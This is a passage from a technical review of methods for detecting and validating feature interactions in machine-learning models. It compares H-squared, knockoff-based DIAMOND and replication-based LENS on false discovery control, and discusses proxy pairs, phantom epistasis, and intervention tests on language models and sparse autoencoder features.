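The categories can overlap. H-squared measures a different quantity from interaction energy, even on a perfectly known function. On a fitted model, it also magnifies training errors in pairs that have almost no effect. A mixed derivative of zero on a saturated XOR network is correct for small changes but misses the interaction the user was probably looking for.

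### What agreement is worth

Oh points out that agreement between two methods can't by itself establish that either one is faithful to the model. Methods that share an assumption fail together. For example, all gradient methods return zero on an unsmoothed ReLU network, and all finite differences from the baseline (1, 0) miss the interaction in x₁x₂ at (1, 1).

Duroux and colleagues also ran ten tools, in 34 configurations, on genetic data from about 66,000 people, half of them with inflammatory bowel disease. EpiBlaster and linear regression shared 944 of their top 1,000 variant pairs, as expected, since EpiBlaster is a form of linear regression with an added filter. EpiBlaster shared 530 with BOOST, another regression method that represents genes in more detail. The three most frequently reported pairs appeared in 13 configurations, including every run of these three tools. Treating each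 run as independent evidence would therefore count regression several times.

Nobody knows the true interactions in those data, but the simulated data show that two tools can agree on pairs that are mostly false. Logistic regression and EpiBlaster had the most similar lists of all the tools, and their overlap corresponds to 10 of the 15 pairs in each list. Each list contained only two true pairs, so at least eight of the ten shared pairs were false. Some of these may be proxy pairs, since neighbouring variants are often correlated and both tools would respond to them in the same way.

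Combining all six lists didn't help either. Together they contained 62 pairs, six of them true, and LightGBM had found all six on its own. A statistical method for building a consensus from the lists returned 38 pairs, of which two were true. This was a single simulated dataset, and combining tools may work better elsewhere, but it shows that a consensus can drop true pairs found by the most successful tool if most of the others missed them.

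Agreement between detectors is stronger evidence when they could have failed in different ways. If Integrated Hessians on a smooth network and a finite difference between real rows both detect the same interacting pair, neither a flat region near the input nor extrapolation is likely to explain the result. Both detectors would still report an interaction that the model had learned from noise, because both test the same model.

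## Deciding which pairs to report

A detector scores every pair of features, so the user has to decide how many to report. Many users keep the top five or ten pairs. Gao and Sun use the French motor insurance data to show that this can include interactions that a second model doesn't reproduce. In a model trained on part of the policies, the interaction between car age and region was the fifth strongest of 36. A second model of the same kind, trained on other policies, reproduced only 3% of its pattern. Each model had learned corrections for new cars in each region, based on a few hundred to a few thousand cars, and the two sets of corrections did not match. By contrast, the second model reproduced 78% of the pattern for car age and brand, the strongest pair.

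More features make the problem worse. Nearly every pair of features in a fitted model interacts a little, and 50 features form 1,225 pairs. Even if none of those pairs truly interacted, a valid test with a 5% false positive rate would report about 60 of them.

Testing whether an interaction in the model differs from zero doesn't help. *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution* (Lee, Sood and Craven, 2018) tests whether a pair's departures from additivity have a median of zero over held-out rows. On synthetic data, at most 5% of the reported pairs were false on average, and the share of true pairs found rose from 13% with 32 rows to 95% with 16,384. But the simulated models were the true formula plus fresh random noise in every prediction, which averages out over many rows. The noise a real model has learned is a fixed part of the model, so with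 enough rows this test would also report accidental interactions, however small.

Choosing the number of pairs by predictive accuracy has a different weakness, because a pair that doesn't interact can still improve the predictions. FAST ranks pairs for an additive model, and Gao and Sun used the validation error to choose how many to add. On a function with three interactions and 50 features, this rule kept 20 pairs, the most they allowed, in every run. Most of the false pairs contained one feature with a curved main effect, and their terms helped to fit the part of the curve that the model had missed.

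### Error rates

The false discovery proportion is the share of reported pairs that are false, and power is the share of true pairs that a method reports. Suppose there are 12 true interactions and a method reports 8 pairs, 6 of them true. Its false discovery proportion is 2/8 = 0.25 and its power is 6/12 = 0.50. An empty list has a false discovery proportion of 0.

The false discovery rate is the expected value of this proportion over repeated datasets. If four datasets give 0.25, 0, 0.10 and 0.25, the average is 0.15. A method that keeps the rate below 0.2 can still occasionally return a list in which half the pairs are false. On a null design, the proportion is 1 whenever the method reports anything, so the false discovery rate is the share of runs in which it reports at least one pair.

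### Refitting on data without interactions

One way to set a cutoff is to find out how high the scores get when there is nothing to find. Friedman and Popescu do this in four steps:

1. Fit an additive model to the real data.
2. Create artificial outcomes by adding the additive model's errors, shuffled between rows, to its predictions.
3. Train the full model on the artificial outcomes, with the same settings as the original, and calculate H-squared for every pair.
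4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

The artificial data keep the real features and their correlations but contain no interactions. A score on the real data that is higher than nearly all the scores on the artificial data is therefore evidence of an interaction. Friedman and Popescu used ten refits, enough to estimate an average and a rough spread for each score.

Deciding on 1,225 pairs takes far more. With B refits, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 100 refits can't give less than 0.0099. Gao and Sun combine the p-values with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which controls the false discovery rate however the pairs depend on each other. To keep k of m pairs at a level of 0.05, it requires p-values of at most:

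0.05 × k / (m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m))

For 1,225 pairs, the sum in brackets is 7.69. Keeping three pairs requires p-values of about 0.000016, which takes around 63,000 refits, or five days at seven seconds each. With 100 refits the procedure can't keep any pairs, because even keeping all 1,225 would require p-values below 0.0065, which 100 refits can't produce. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which assumes that the p-values are independent or positively related, would still need about 8,200 refits to keep three pairs.

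Gao and Sun ran the method with 100 refits on 440 datasets, and it never reported a pair. They then approximated the artificial scores by a normal curve, which allows much smaller p-values. On the function with three interactions, this version reported 74 pairs on average. Most of the false pairs joined two irrelevant features, and H-squared for such pairs varies widely from fit to fit. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes a similar failure on another benchmark, where H-squared ranked two pairs of irrelevant features above the true pair.

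These results are evidence against H-squared with a normal curve but not against refitting in general, because Gao and Sun's comparison does not include refits combined with interaction energy, which might do much better. Refitting has another weakness when interactions are strong. The additive model can't represent them, so they end up in its errors, and shuffling those errors turns the interactions into noise. In the sparse design, interactions account for most of the variance, so the artificial outcomes are mostly noise, and a model trained on them may behave quite differently from the model under test.

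### Knockoff features

DIAMOND, the method by Chen and colleagues, gives the model extra features known to be useless and checks how high they score. It creates an artificial copy, called a knockoff, of every real feature. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged. For example, if x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.6, the knockoff of x₁ must also have a correlation of 0.6 with x₂. A knockoff must also contain no information about the outcome beyond what the real features provide.

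DIAMOND trains one model on both the real features and the knockoffs, then scores all pairs with an existing detector, such as a version of Expected Hessians for neural networks or TreeSHAP for trees. A pair that contains a knockoff can't be a true interaction, so these pairs show how high false pairs can score.

This works only if pairs of real features that don't interact score like pairs that include a knockoff. Raw scores don't meet that condition, because two features with strong main effects tend to score higher than two irrelevant ones, even if neither pair interacts. *DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023), an earlier version of the idea, divides each pair's score by the geometric mean of the two features' individual scores. DIAMOND instead uses a regression to predict each pair's score from the individual scores, then subtracts the prediction from the actual score. A pair that scores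 9 when the regression predicts 5 is left with 4. Without this step, DIAMOND failed to keep its error rate below the target on F1 to F10.

To set the cutoff, DIAMOND estimates how many of the pairs above it are false:

estimated false pairs = pairs with at least one knockoff − 2 × pairs with two knockoffs

Suppose that 20 pairs of real features are above the cutoff, along with seven pairs that contain at least one knockoff, including two pairs made of two knockoffs. The estimate is 7 − 2 × 2 = 3 false pairs, or 3/20 = 0.15 of the list. The subtraction is necessary because two features that don't belong in any interaction can form a pair in four equally likely ways (real–real, real–knockoff, knockoff–real and knockoff–knockoff), so there are about three pairs with a knockoff for every false real pair. DIAMOND uses the lowest cutoff that keeps the estimated share of false pairs within the target.

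This estimate works poorly for short lists. The usual knockoff filter for single features adds 1 to the estimated number of false discoveries as a precaution. At a target of 0.1 it therefore needs at least ten selections, so in the tests of *SelectPFN* (2026) it found almost nothing when only five to eight features mattered. DIAMOND's formula leaves out the 1, so it can report just two or three pairs. But on data without interactions, even if all false pairs scored alike, the top pair would consist of two real features a quarter of the time, and DIAMOND would report it. Its false discovery rate would then be at least 0.25, above its usual target of 0.2.

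Chen and colleagues tested DIAMOND on F1 to F10 with several kinds of models. Its error rate stayed below 0.2, even with knockoffs made by shuffling each feature separately. They regard these knockoffs as invalid, but the features in this test are independent, and shuffled copies of independent features meet the definition of knockoffs. The result is therefore little evidence of how DIAMOND performs when the features are correlated and the knockoffs are poor.

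### Replication in a second model

LENS, the method by Gao and Sun, needs neither knockoffs nor thousands of refits. It splits the data into three parts, trains a model on the first, trains another of the same kind on the second, and uses the third to compare them. For each pair, it takes the tables of remainders behind interaction energy and checks how much of the first model's pattern appears in the second:

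share reproduced = average of (first table × second table) / average of (first table)²

The function used to compare the detectors had remainders of 0.75 and −0.75. If the second model has remainders of 0.60 and −0.60 in the same cells, it reproduces 0.45/0.5625 = 80% of the pattern. If its remainders are −0.75 and 0.75, the interaction is just as strong but reversed, and the share is −100%.

Comparing the patterns is essential. When Gao and Sun required only that the interaction be strong in both models, about half of the pairs they reported on the sparse design were false. Two models trained on different data often learn strong interactions for the same pairs, but with different patterns.

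Replication alone still isn't enough, because two models of the same kind also make the same systematic errors, such as the false interaction in the small decision tree described earlier. LENS therefore also has a minimum-strength rule. The reproduced strength, which is the pair's strength in the first model times the share reproduced, must be significantly above the largest of three values:

- a quarter of the pair's own strength in the first model
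- a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs
- 2% of the standard deviation of the model's predictions

The floor matters most when there are no interactions. Every pair is then weak, so comparing each pair with the others excludes few of them. Without the floor, LENS on a neural network reported an average of 403 pairs on a null design with 50 features.

LENS calculates its p-values from the rows in the third part of the data, not from refits, so they can be extremely small. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to all pairs. But each model gets only a third of the data. On the insurance data, the average list grew from 6.6 to 12 pairs as the number of policies per model rose from 20,000 to about 184,000.

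### How the methods compare

Gao and Sun compared the methods on their own sparse and null designs, with 50 features and 20 random seeds. They also included *iLOCO* (2025), which retrains the model without each feature in a pair, and again without both, then compares the errors. DIAMOND had a target of 0.2, and the other tests used a level of 0.05.

| Method | Model | Pairs reported, sparse | False discovery proportion, sparse | Power, sparse | Null runs with any report, independent features | Null runs with any report, correlated features |
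|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | Boosted trees | 3.0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 10% | 5% |
| LENS | Neural network | 3.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 15% |
| DIAMOND | Boosted trees | 4.0 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 90% | 90% |
| DIAMOND | Neural network | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 65% | 90% |
| H-squared, refits and normal curve | Boosted trees | 74 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| iLOCO, retrained for every pair | Boosted trees | 399 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 45% | 15% |
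| FAST | Additive model with pair terms | 20 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 30% | 60% |

DIAMOND's 0.18 on the sparse design is within its target of 0.2, but lowering the target to 0.05 reduced it only to 0.17. DIAMOND fails more clearly on the null designs. In 96% of its false pairs with boosted trees, both features had main effects. According to Gao and Sun, the trees spread a little of the curved main effects over the pair, and the knockoffs can't reproduce this because they have no effects of their own. The regression step meant to remove such traces evidently leaves some behind.

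On F1 to F10, LENS reported no false pairs, while 7% to 10% of the pairs DIAMOND reported were false. LENS found 62% of the labelled pairs with trees and 66% with a network, compared with about 30% for DIAMOND. Many of the pairs LENS missed are too weak to pass its floor. LENS still found a larger share than DIAMOND when Gao and Sun counted only the stronger pairs.

LENS's developers ran this comparison, and their choice of floor favors their method. In pilot runs with other random seeds, 2% was the smallest floor they tried that rarely produced reports on the null designs and almost always gave the exact list on the sparse design, so they chose it. LENS then gets its best results on these same designs. This advantage is too small to explain the gap between LENS and H-squared with refits, but the gap between LENS and DIAMOND could narrow in a test on new designs.

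The methods also test different hypotheses, so the same pair can be an error for one and a correct discovery for another:

| Method | When a reported pair is an error |
|---|---|
| H-squared with refits | The score is no higher than the same training procedure would produce on additive data |
| DIAMOND | The outcome doesn't depend on the pair's interaction once the true interactions are known |
| LENS | A second model doesn't reproduce the pattern at the required strength |

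DIAMOND is right to report a real interaction that moves predictions by only 1% of their spread, while LENS is right to leave it out. The results table scores every method against the written formula, which is closest to DIAMOND's hypothesis but matches none of the three exactly.

### Proxy pairs

The difference matters most for correlated features. In the design with one true interaction, x₀x₁, and noisy copies of both features, LENS on boosted trees returned the true pair plus two proxy pairs in 19 of 20 runs. The proxy pairs are false under the written formula, so the false discovery proportion in those runs is 0.67. With a neural network, LENS returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. With 50 features, DIAMOND's false discovery proportion was 0.35 with trees and 0.12 with a network, but it missed the true pair in 45% and 80% of the runs, respectively. The 0.12 is low mainly because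 most of the lists were empty.

The proxy pairs are real interactions in the trees. Changing a copied feature while holding the original fixed changes the prediction by an amount that depends on the other feature in the pair. The effect recurs in a model trained on new data, at about a seventh of the true pair's strength. Whether these pairs are errors depends on the purpose, as does the choice of answer key. An auditor who wants to know how the model will react when a copy is missing or wrongly recorded needs to see them, while a scientist studying the world should count them as errors.

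An interaction can replicate even when none exists in the world. Geneticists call this phantom epistasis. de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, show that it can arise between genetic markers when a nearby variant has a purely additive effect. According to *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*, the variant must be correlated with the product of the markers after accounting for each marker alone. As an extreme case, suppose that a harmful variant occurs in exactly those people who carry two harmless markers. A model trained only on the markers must use their product to predict the disease, and the interaction will appear again in every new sample from the same population. No test on the same features, including LENS, can reveal the missing variant.

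When the correlated features are all in the data, a tester can make trees favor features already used in the same branch when choosing splits, as Friedman and Popescu do. This discourages interactions between a feature and its own copy, such as (x₀, x₂), but a tree can still combine x₀ with x₃, the copy of its true partner. Gao and Sun suggest using a different kind of model for the replication, since the network rarely learned the proxies. They haven't tested this, and it might also remove true interactions that only one kind of model can learn.

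A more cautious option is to report groups. In a study of a herpes virus, Lee and colleagues grouped neighbouring stretches of the genome with similar inheritance patterns, and reported a whole group when they couldn't tell which part of it mattered. Their interaction test also works on groups. For the design above, the reported finding would be that x₀ or its copy interacts with x₁ or its copy. This is less precise than a list of pairs, but it is true for both the formula and the trees.

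### Setting the minimum strength

In practice, the floor determines the length of LENS's lists far more than the significance level does. Changing the level from 0.01 to 0.2 did not alter any list on the synthetic data, while changing the floor had large effects:

| Floor, as a share of the predictions' standard deviation | Null runs with any report (trees / network) | Power on F1–F10, pairs above 2% (trees / network) |
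|---|---|---|
| None | 93% / 100% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 1% | 33% / 45% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 2% | 6% / 7% | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| 3% | 0% / 2% | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| 5% | 0% / 0% | 0.64 / 0.70 |
| 10% | 0% / 0% | 0.16 / 0.22 |

A floor of 10% also removes nearly all the proxy pairs from the trees' lists, but it removes most true interactions too. No floor can separate a proxy pair from an equally weak true interaction.

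The floor was useful on two real credit datasets, where a flexible model predicted no better than an additive one. With the floor, LENS kept averages of 2 and 5.2 pairs, and adding them to the additive model left its predictions the same or slightly better. Without it, LENS kept 23 and 35 pairs, and the predictions got worse. But the short lists were unstable. For one dataset, the lists from five random splits had almost no pairs in common.

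A floor based on an average over the data can exclude interactions that matter a great deal to a few people. Suppose 2% of patients take one drug and, independently, 2% take another, and the combination raises the predicted risk by a full standard deviation of the model's predictions. Only four patients in 10,000 take both, so the strength of the interaction is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 standard deviations. This is just below the floor, so LENS would leave out a pair that a doctor would want to know about.

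The floor also depends on features outside the pair. If an insurer adds a feature that doubles the spread of the predictions, a floor set at 2% of that spread also doubles, and a pair can drop off the list even though its interaction hasn't changed. Gao and Sun suggest replacing the percentage with an effect size from the application, such as a 1% change in the claim rate. Someone who knows the consequences of missing an interaction should choose that effect size before seeing the list. If rare combinations matter, they should also set a minimum effect within the affected group, because averaging over all rows will hide it.

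## What a good test score says about a real network

The true interactions in a real network are unknown, so the usual reason to trust a detector's list is that the detector found interactions that testers had planted elsewhere. This inference works only if the real interactions resemble the planted ones in form, strength and how they depend on other features. The test network and the real one also need similar architectures, and the baseline has to represent a feature's absence equally well in both.

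### What a perfect score is worth

Suppose a detector finds all 20 planted interactions. A detector with a recall of 0.86 would do this about 5% of the time, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. The 95% lower bound on recall is therefore about 0.86. To raise the bound to 0.95, the detector would have to find all 59 of 59 planted interactions.

This calculation assumes that the planted interactions are independent draws from the same population as the real network's interactions. Twenty products planted in one network are closer to a single draw, because whatever lets the detector find one probably lets it find the others. A difference between the populations is a bigger problem. If only half of the real interactions are of the planted kind, the test sets no lower limit on recall for the other half, and the lower bound on overall recall drops to 0.43.

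Recall also doesn't measure how often a detector reports interactions that don't exist. If a tester runs the detector on 200 pairs without an interaction and it reports none of them, the tester can conclude, again with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is below 1.5%. In a network with 1,225 pairs, the detector could still make up to about 18 false reports.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, give a reason to expect planted interactions to differ from real ones. They average a pair's finite difference separately for each number of other features present. In networks for images, text and 3D shapes, these averages were large when few or nearly all other features were present, and small in between. They attribute this to the much larger number of different contexts of middling size, which makes the training signals for those contexts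 vary more. With 12 features, a pair has one context with no other feature present, one with all ten, and 252 with exactly five.

Some of the dip may come from the averaging, because positive and negative values can cancel across 252 contexts but not within a single one. But a planted product such as x₁x₂ has the same finite difference in every context, so a detector's success on products is weak evidence that it will work on pairs whose interaction depends on the context.

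### From brackets to English sentences

Jumelet and Zuidema directly tested whether results on formal languages also hold for a real network. They used a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. They kept only sentences of at most 14 tokens, the pieces of text the model reads, so they could calculate the Shapley indices exactly.

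Their answer key was the dependency tree of each sentence, in which every word except the root has a parent word that governs it. They scored a detector by how highly it ranked each word's interaction with its parent, using the average relative rank from their formal-language tests. Random scores again give about 0.5:

| Detector | Zeros | Padding token | Words drawn separately | Words drawn jointly |
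|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

In RoBERTa, the zero baseline was among the best, and it beat jointly drawn replacements for all of the first three detectors. On the bracket language, zeros gave these detectors scores of only 0.56 to 0.68, while jointly drawn replacements gave 0.92 to 0.95. A tester who chose between the two baselines by their bracket scores would have used jointly drawn replacements in RoBERTa, where group ablation then scored at chance level. The replacement words came from a sample of Google Books sentences rather than from the acceptability data, which may account for part of the reversal.

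Jumelet and Zuidema give two possible explanations. The formal-language results may not predict how detectors perform on a language model. Or they may predict it well, and RoBERTa uses dependency structure less than expected. In that case the detectors are right about the model, and dependency structure is the wrong standard for scoring them.

The key can fail, as in the sentence "The king hurt himself". Both "king" and "himself" have "hurt" as their parent, so the tree does not link them, but the sentence is acceptable only if the two words match. A detector that ranks "king" as the strongest partner of "himself" and "hurt" as the second strongest scores only 2/3 for "himself", although its ranking is sensible.

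The correlation between a sentence's score and RoBERTa's acceptability prediction was only 0.14. Jumelet and Zuidema take this as a sign that dependency structure only partly drives the model's judgement. If the dependency tree is a poor guide to the interactions the model uses, even the reversal of the baselines is uncertain. A word's parent in the tree is often next to it, so a detector that only favours neighbouring words could score well above chance. Ranking word pairs by distance alone would be a useful comparison.

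They call the gap between such tests and real models the attribution generalisation problem, and they think it is too early to conclude that small synthetic tasks can't predict behaviour on larger ones. The case study doesn't support choosing a detector for a language model by its score on brackets, but it also doesn't show which detector is right about RoBERTa.

### Equally accurate networks with different interactions

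A detector can describe one network perfectly and still mislead someone who wants to know about the task, because another network with the same accuracy may contain different interactions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, illustrate this with the two formulas for a root of ax² + bx + c = 0:

(−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a  and  (−b − √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

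Both formulas solve the equation exactly. When a is fixed at 1, the interaction between b and c comes entirely from the square root, so it has the same size but opposite signs in the two formulas. They are equally accurate only if either root counts as correct. If the labels always contain the larger root, the formula that subtracts the square root is wrong.

Li and colleagues also trained a network on an Archipelago function that adds a three-feature rule, a twenty-feature rule and the sum of all 40 features. They describe the network as accurate, but its interaction scores separated true pairs from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. They conclude that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the true interactions.

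The conclusion is right, but this function makes it easy to reach. If the inputs are random 1s and −1s, interactions account for about 0.6% of the output's variance, so an additive model could explain the other 99.4%. The twenty-feature rule supplies 190 of the 193 true pairs but almost never applies in such data, so the AUROC would have been only 0.51 even if the network had learned the short rule perfectly and the detector had made no errors.

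Their last test on tabular data uses records of 7,214 defendants in Florida to predict reoffending. They start from one trained network and rescale its inputs by various amounts, keeping every version whose loss rises by at most 0.05. Their interaction score is the rise in loss after replacing both features with random values, minus the rises after replacing each one alone. The table compares the range of scores in these versions with the range in networks trained from different random starting weights:

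| Pair | Rescaled versions | Different starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Age and race | −0.00089 to 0.00207 | −0.000008 to 0.000006 |
| Age and prior offences | −0.00122 to 0.00198 | −0.000010 to 0.000012 |
| Age and current charge | −0.00257 to 0.00268 | −0.000012 to 0.000016 |

All the ranges include zero, so accuracy alone doesn't determine the size or sign of these interactions. But for age and race, the range from rescaling is about 200 times as wide as the range from retraining. Ordinary training apparently produces interactions far from the extremes that the accuracy limit allows.

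The score is also not a finite difference of the model's output, so it can be nonzero for an additive model. Li and colleagues develop their method with root mean squared error. Under that loss, a perfect model of x₁ + x₂ with independent standard normal features has a score of 2 − 1.41 − 1.41 = −0.83.

Differences between accurate models don't matter for a claim about one deployed network. But a criminologist who claims that age and prior offences jointly affect reoffending has to show that models without the interaction predict worse. The direct test is to train models that can't use the two features jointly, as Sorokina and colleagues did with their restricted trees. Neither this test nor replication in a second model can rule out a missing variable as the source of the interaction, as in phantom epistasis.

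### Correct estimates of the wrong quantity

Researchers can also validate a different number from the one a user relies on. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) study a policy that controls a simulated robot arm using two cameras, readings of the arm's position and a written instruction. They divide each of 30 tasks into phases and treat each input in each phase as a feature. To remove a feature, they replace that input during that phase and run the whole task again. The output is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails.

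Nobody knows the true contribution of a camera in a real task, so Kim and Park tested their estimator on artificial games small enough to try every combination of features. One game had only additive effects, another had effects that depended on earlier steps, and a third had planted interactions between phases. With 128 random orders of adding features, the estimated Shapley values were off by less than 0.03 on average, and their rank correlation with the true ranking was above 0.89 in every game.

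This is good evidence for the Shapley values of single features. Each interaction score in the same study is instead the pair's finite difference averaged over 32 contexts, with small and large contexts represented evenly. Kim and Park state that this average does not approximate the Shapley interaction index, although the two would coincide if all contexts of a given size were equally likely.

The interaction scores were checked by measuring selected pairs again in 32 new contexts. Pairs chosen for positive interaction averaged +0.182, those chosen for negative interaction averaged −0.066, and control pairs averaged +0.006. The scores are therefore reproducible on average, but nobody has compared them with a known interaction.

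The robustness check has the same gap. Kim and Park replaced camera images with an average image, a grey one, a blurred one or noise, and the resulting rankings of single features correlated at 0.73 to 0.82. They calculated the interactions only with average replacements, even though changing the replacement can affect pairs more than single features.

An estimate can be exact and still measure the wrong quantity, and taking more samples doesn't fix that. Suppose the robot succeeds with either camera and fails only when it has neither. The Shapley value of each camera is 0.5, removing one camera lowers success by 0, and the finite difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. An engineer needs the 0 to judge whether the robot can cope with a broken camera, and the −1 to judge whether the cameras can substitute for each other.

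One of the study's main results also needs careful interpretation. Among 1,046 pairs with negative scores, the later feature raised the success rate by 0.025 when the earlier one was present and by 0.082 when it was missing. By definition, a negative score means that the later feature helps more without the earlier one, so choosing pairs by that score makes such a gap likely. The pairs that Kim and Park remeasured in new contexts are better evidence.

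### Testing a reported pair on the network itself

A tester can avoid much of the transfer problem by intervening on the network in question. For the two words in the example sentence, this takes four sentences. Suppose that RoBERTa gave them these acceptability scores on the logit scale:

| | himself | herself |
|---|---|---|
| The king hurt … | 3 | −3 |
| The queen hurt … | −3 | 3 |

The finite difference is 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12, while a model that scored the two words separately would give 0. The model could plausibly receive all four sentences, and no word has to stand for "absent". The tester should write down the expected sign and rough size before running the model, then repeat the test with other verbs and longer sentences.

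In *Shared relations, specific choices*, Shu (2026) applies this design to three small language models. The prompts contain facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", followed by a question about one of the two people. Shu varies both colours independently and splits the model's hidden state into a main effect for each colour and an interaction. At a middle layer, the interaction made up 49% to 82% of the total squared size of these effects. In a comparison task on subject-verb agreement, its share stayed below 10% at every depth Shu examined.

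Another version of the prompts adds shapes. Two colours or two shapes interacted strongly even when the question was about the other attribute, but a colour and a shape hardly interacted (about 1% or less). Colour-shape pairs make good controls because they come from the same network and the same kind of prompt as the pairs that interact.

These interactions are in the hidden state but may not be in the answer. The right answer about Lina depends only on Lina's colour, so a model can answer perfectly without any interaction between the two colours in its output. A claim about an interaction therefore has to include the output it refers to. It also has to include the context, because in one of the models, Qwen2.5, adding the same vector with the same strength had opposite effects on the choice of answer in two kinds of prompt.

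### Interactions between internal features

Interpretability researchers often look for interactions between internal features instead of words. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations as a sum of learned feature directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Although the features are added together, later layers can still make them interact. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a later step multiplies two copies of x. Adding δ₁ to one copy and δ₂ to the other changes the output from x² to x² + xδ₁ + xδ₂ + δ₁δ₂. The last term is the interaction, which neither change produces alone. Attention layers contain such products.

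Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much such interactions matter. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active features and recorded the effect on behaviour such as subject-verb agreement. They fitted an additive model to 256 subsets and used it to predict the effects of removing another 128. Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the measured effects. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the average to 0.996, with an improvement in all 18 combinations. Pair terms also did better than an equal number of randomly chosen three-feature terms.

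Interactions mattered more when Ma and colleagues added feature directions to steer a model's answers to exam questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance in new combinations unexplained, and adding pair terms lowered this to 39%. The remaining 39% comes from both fitting error and interactions among three or more directions.

This experiment can test whether a list of interactions is complete even when the true interactions are unknown. If the list contains nearly all of them, a model built from it should predict new combinations almost perfectly. However, the test covers only the chosen features, with everything else in the network held fixed. It can also miss a pair whose interaction changes sign between contexts, because the pair term comes from an average that may be close to zero.

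Scores that take less compute need the same check. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses weights and activations to score interactions between features that span several layers. In a small story-writing model, removing features according to this score had qualitatively similar effects to removing them according to the Shapley-Taylor index. But the score measures how much a weaker feature adds to a neuron's input, which isn't always an interaction. A ReLU neuron that receives 2 from one feature and 1 from another outputs 3, the sum of what it would output for each alone. Removing each feature separately and then both together would show that this pair is additive.

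Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, show why agreement between methods can't replace intervention. They used three attribution methods to score single features of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 by their importance for the sentiment of film reviews. The methods' scores had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but at most 0.28 with the measured effect sizes from steering the features. Some of this gap may exist because the methods explained a separate classifier trained on the features, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output.

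They also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, the best attribution scores identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and they warn that an ablation with no effect doesn't prove that no feature matters. Ablation can also miss features that matter in the two-camera example, where removing either camera alone changes nothing.

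### Making the interventions informative

A prediction is most useful when it concerns the interaction itself. For example, if removing two features separately lowers the output by 2 and by 3, a reported interaction of +1 implies that removing both lowers the output by 4. A measured drop of 5 would refute the reported interaction.

Some recent studies already record their predictions before running the experiment. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), on how language models choose between valid numbers, fixes its predictions and criteria internally before the corresponding run and labels exploratory analyses separately. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) predicted how much each of 303 single-feature ablations would change a model's output distribution, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured changes.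 Interactions are harder to predict because each one is the small difference between a joint effect and the sum of two single effects.

Replacement values should stay within the range that the network normally handles. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), which used extreme values, suppressing two of three features by 500 units each left most answers about recipes readable but broke the answers about engines. Suppressing any one of the three by 1,000 units also broke the engine answers, so the breakdown may reflect the total size of the change rather than an interaction.

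One remedy is to take replacement values from other inputs. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) did this with two components of a language model's hidden state that represent a number. When both components came from the same two-digit number, the model produced that number in 74.5% of cases. When they came from different numbers, it produced the expected mixture in about half of cases. Changing only the component tied to the current digit produced that mixture in 7.5% of cases. Each replacement value is realistic by itself, but a mismatched pair may still be a state that the network never reaches on its own.

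Another remedy is to train the network to handle missing inputs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B to reconstruct text with some tokens replaced by a mask. Masking a token therefore gives the model a kind of input it was trained on throughout, but this helps only with models trained this way.

Matched controls show how much damage an intervention does regardless of which features it targets. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine selected features together lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random features with similar activity lowered it only to 93.6%. The selected features therefore matter as a group, but testing whether they interact would also require removing them separately.

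The output scale matters here, as it does for classifiers. Many studies of internal features measure the change in a language model's loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this loss is nonlinear. A tester should therefore check that an interaction in the loss also appears in the logits.

### Planting interactions in the same network

None of these checks measures how many interactions a detector misses. To measure that, the tester can fine-tune a copy of the real network to add a known interaction. The tester picks two words that rarely occur together, writes training sentences covering all four combinations of each word being present or absent, and rewards a particular output only when both are present. The tester also fine-tunes a second copy on similar sentences without the interaction, as a control. After confirming that only the first copy learned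 the interaction, the tester runs the detector on both.

Jumelet and Zuidema cite earlier work that tested methods for single features by putting shortcuts into training data, and the same approach works for pairs. The planted interactions are then in a network with the same architecture, size and baseline as the real one. Their strength is the easiest property to match. If the pairs reported in the original network have finite differences between 0.3 and 1 on the logit scale, planted pairs with a finite difference of 5 would be too easy to detect.

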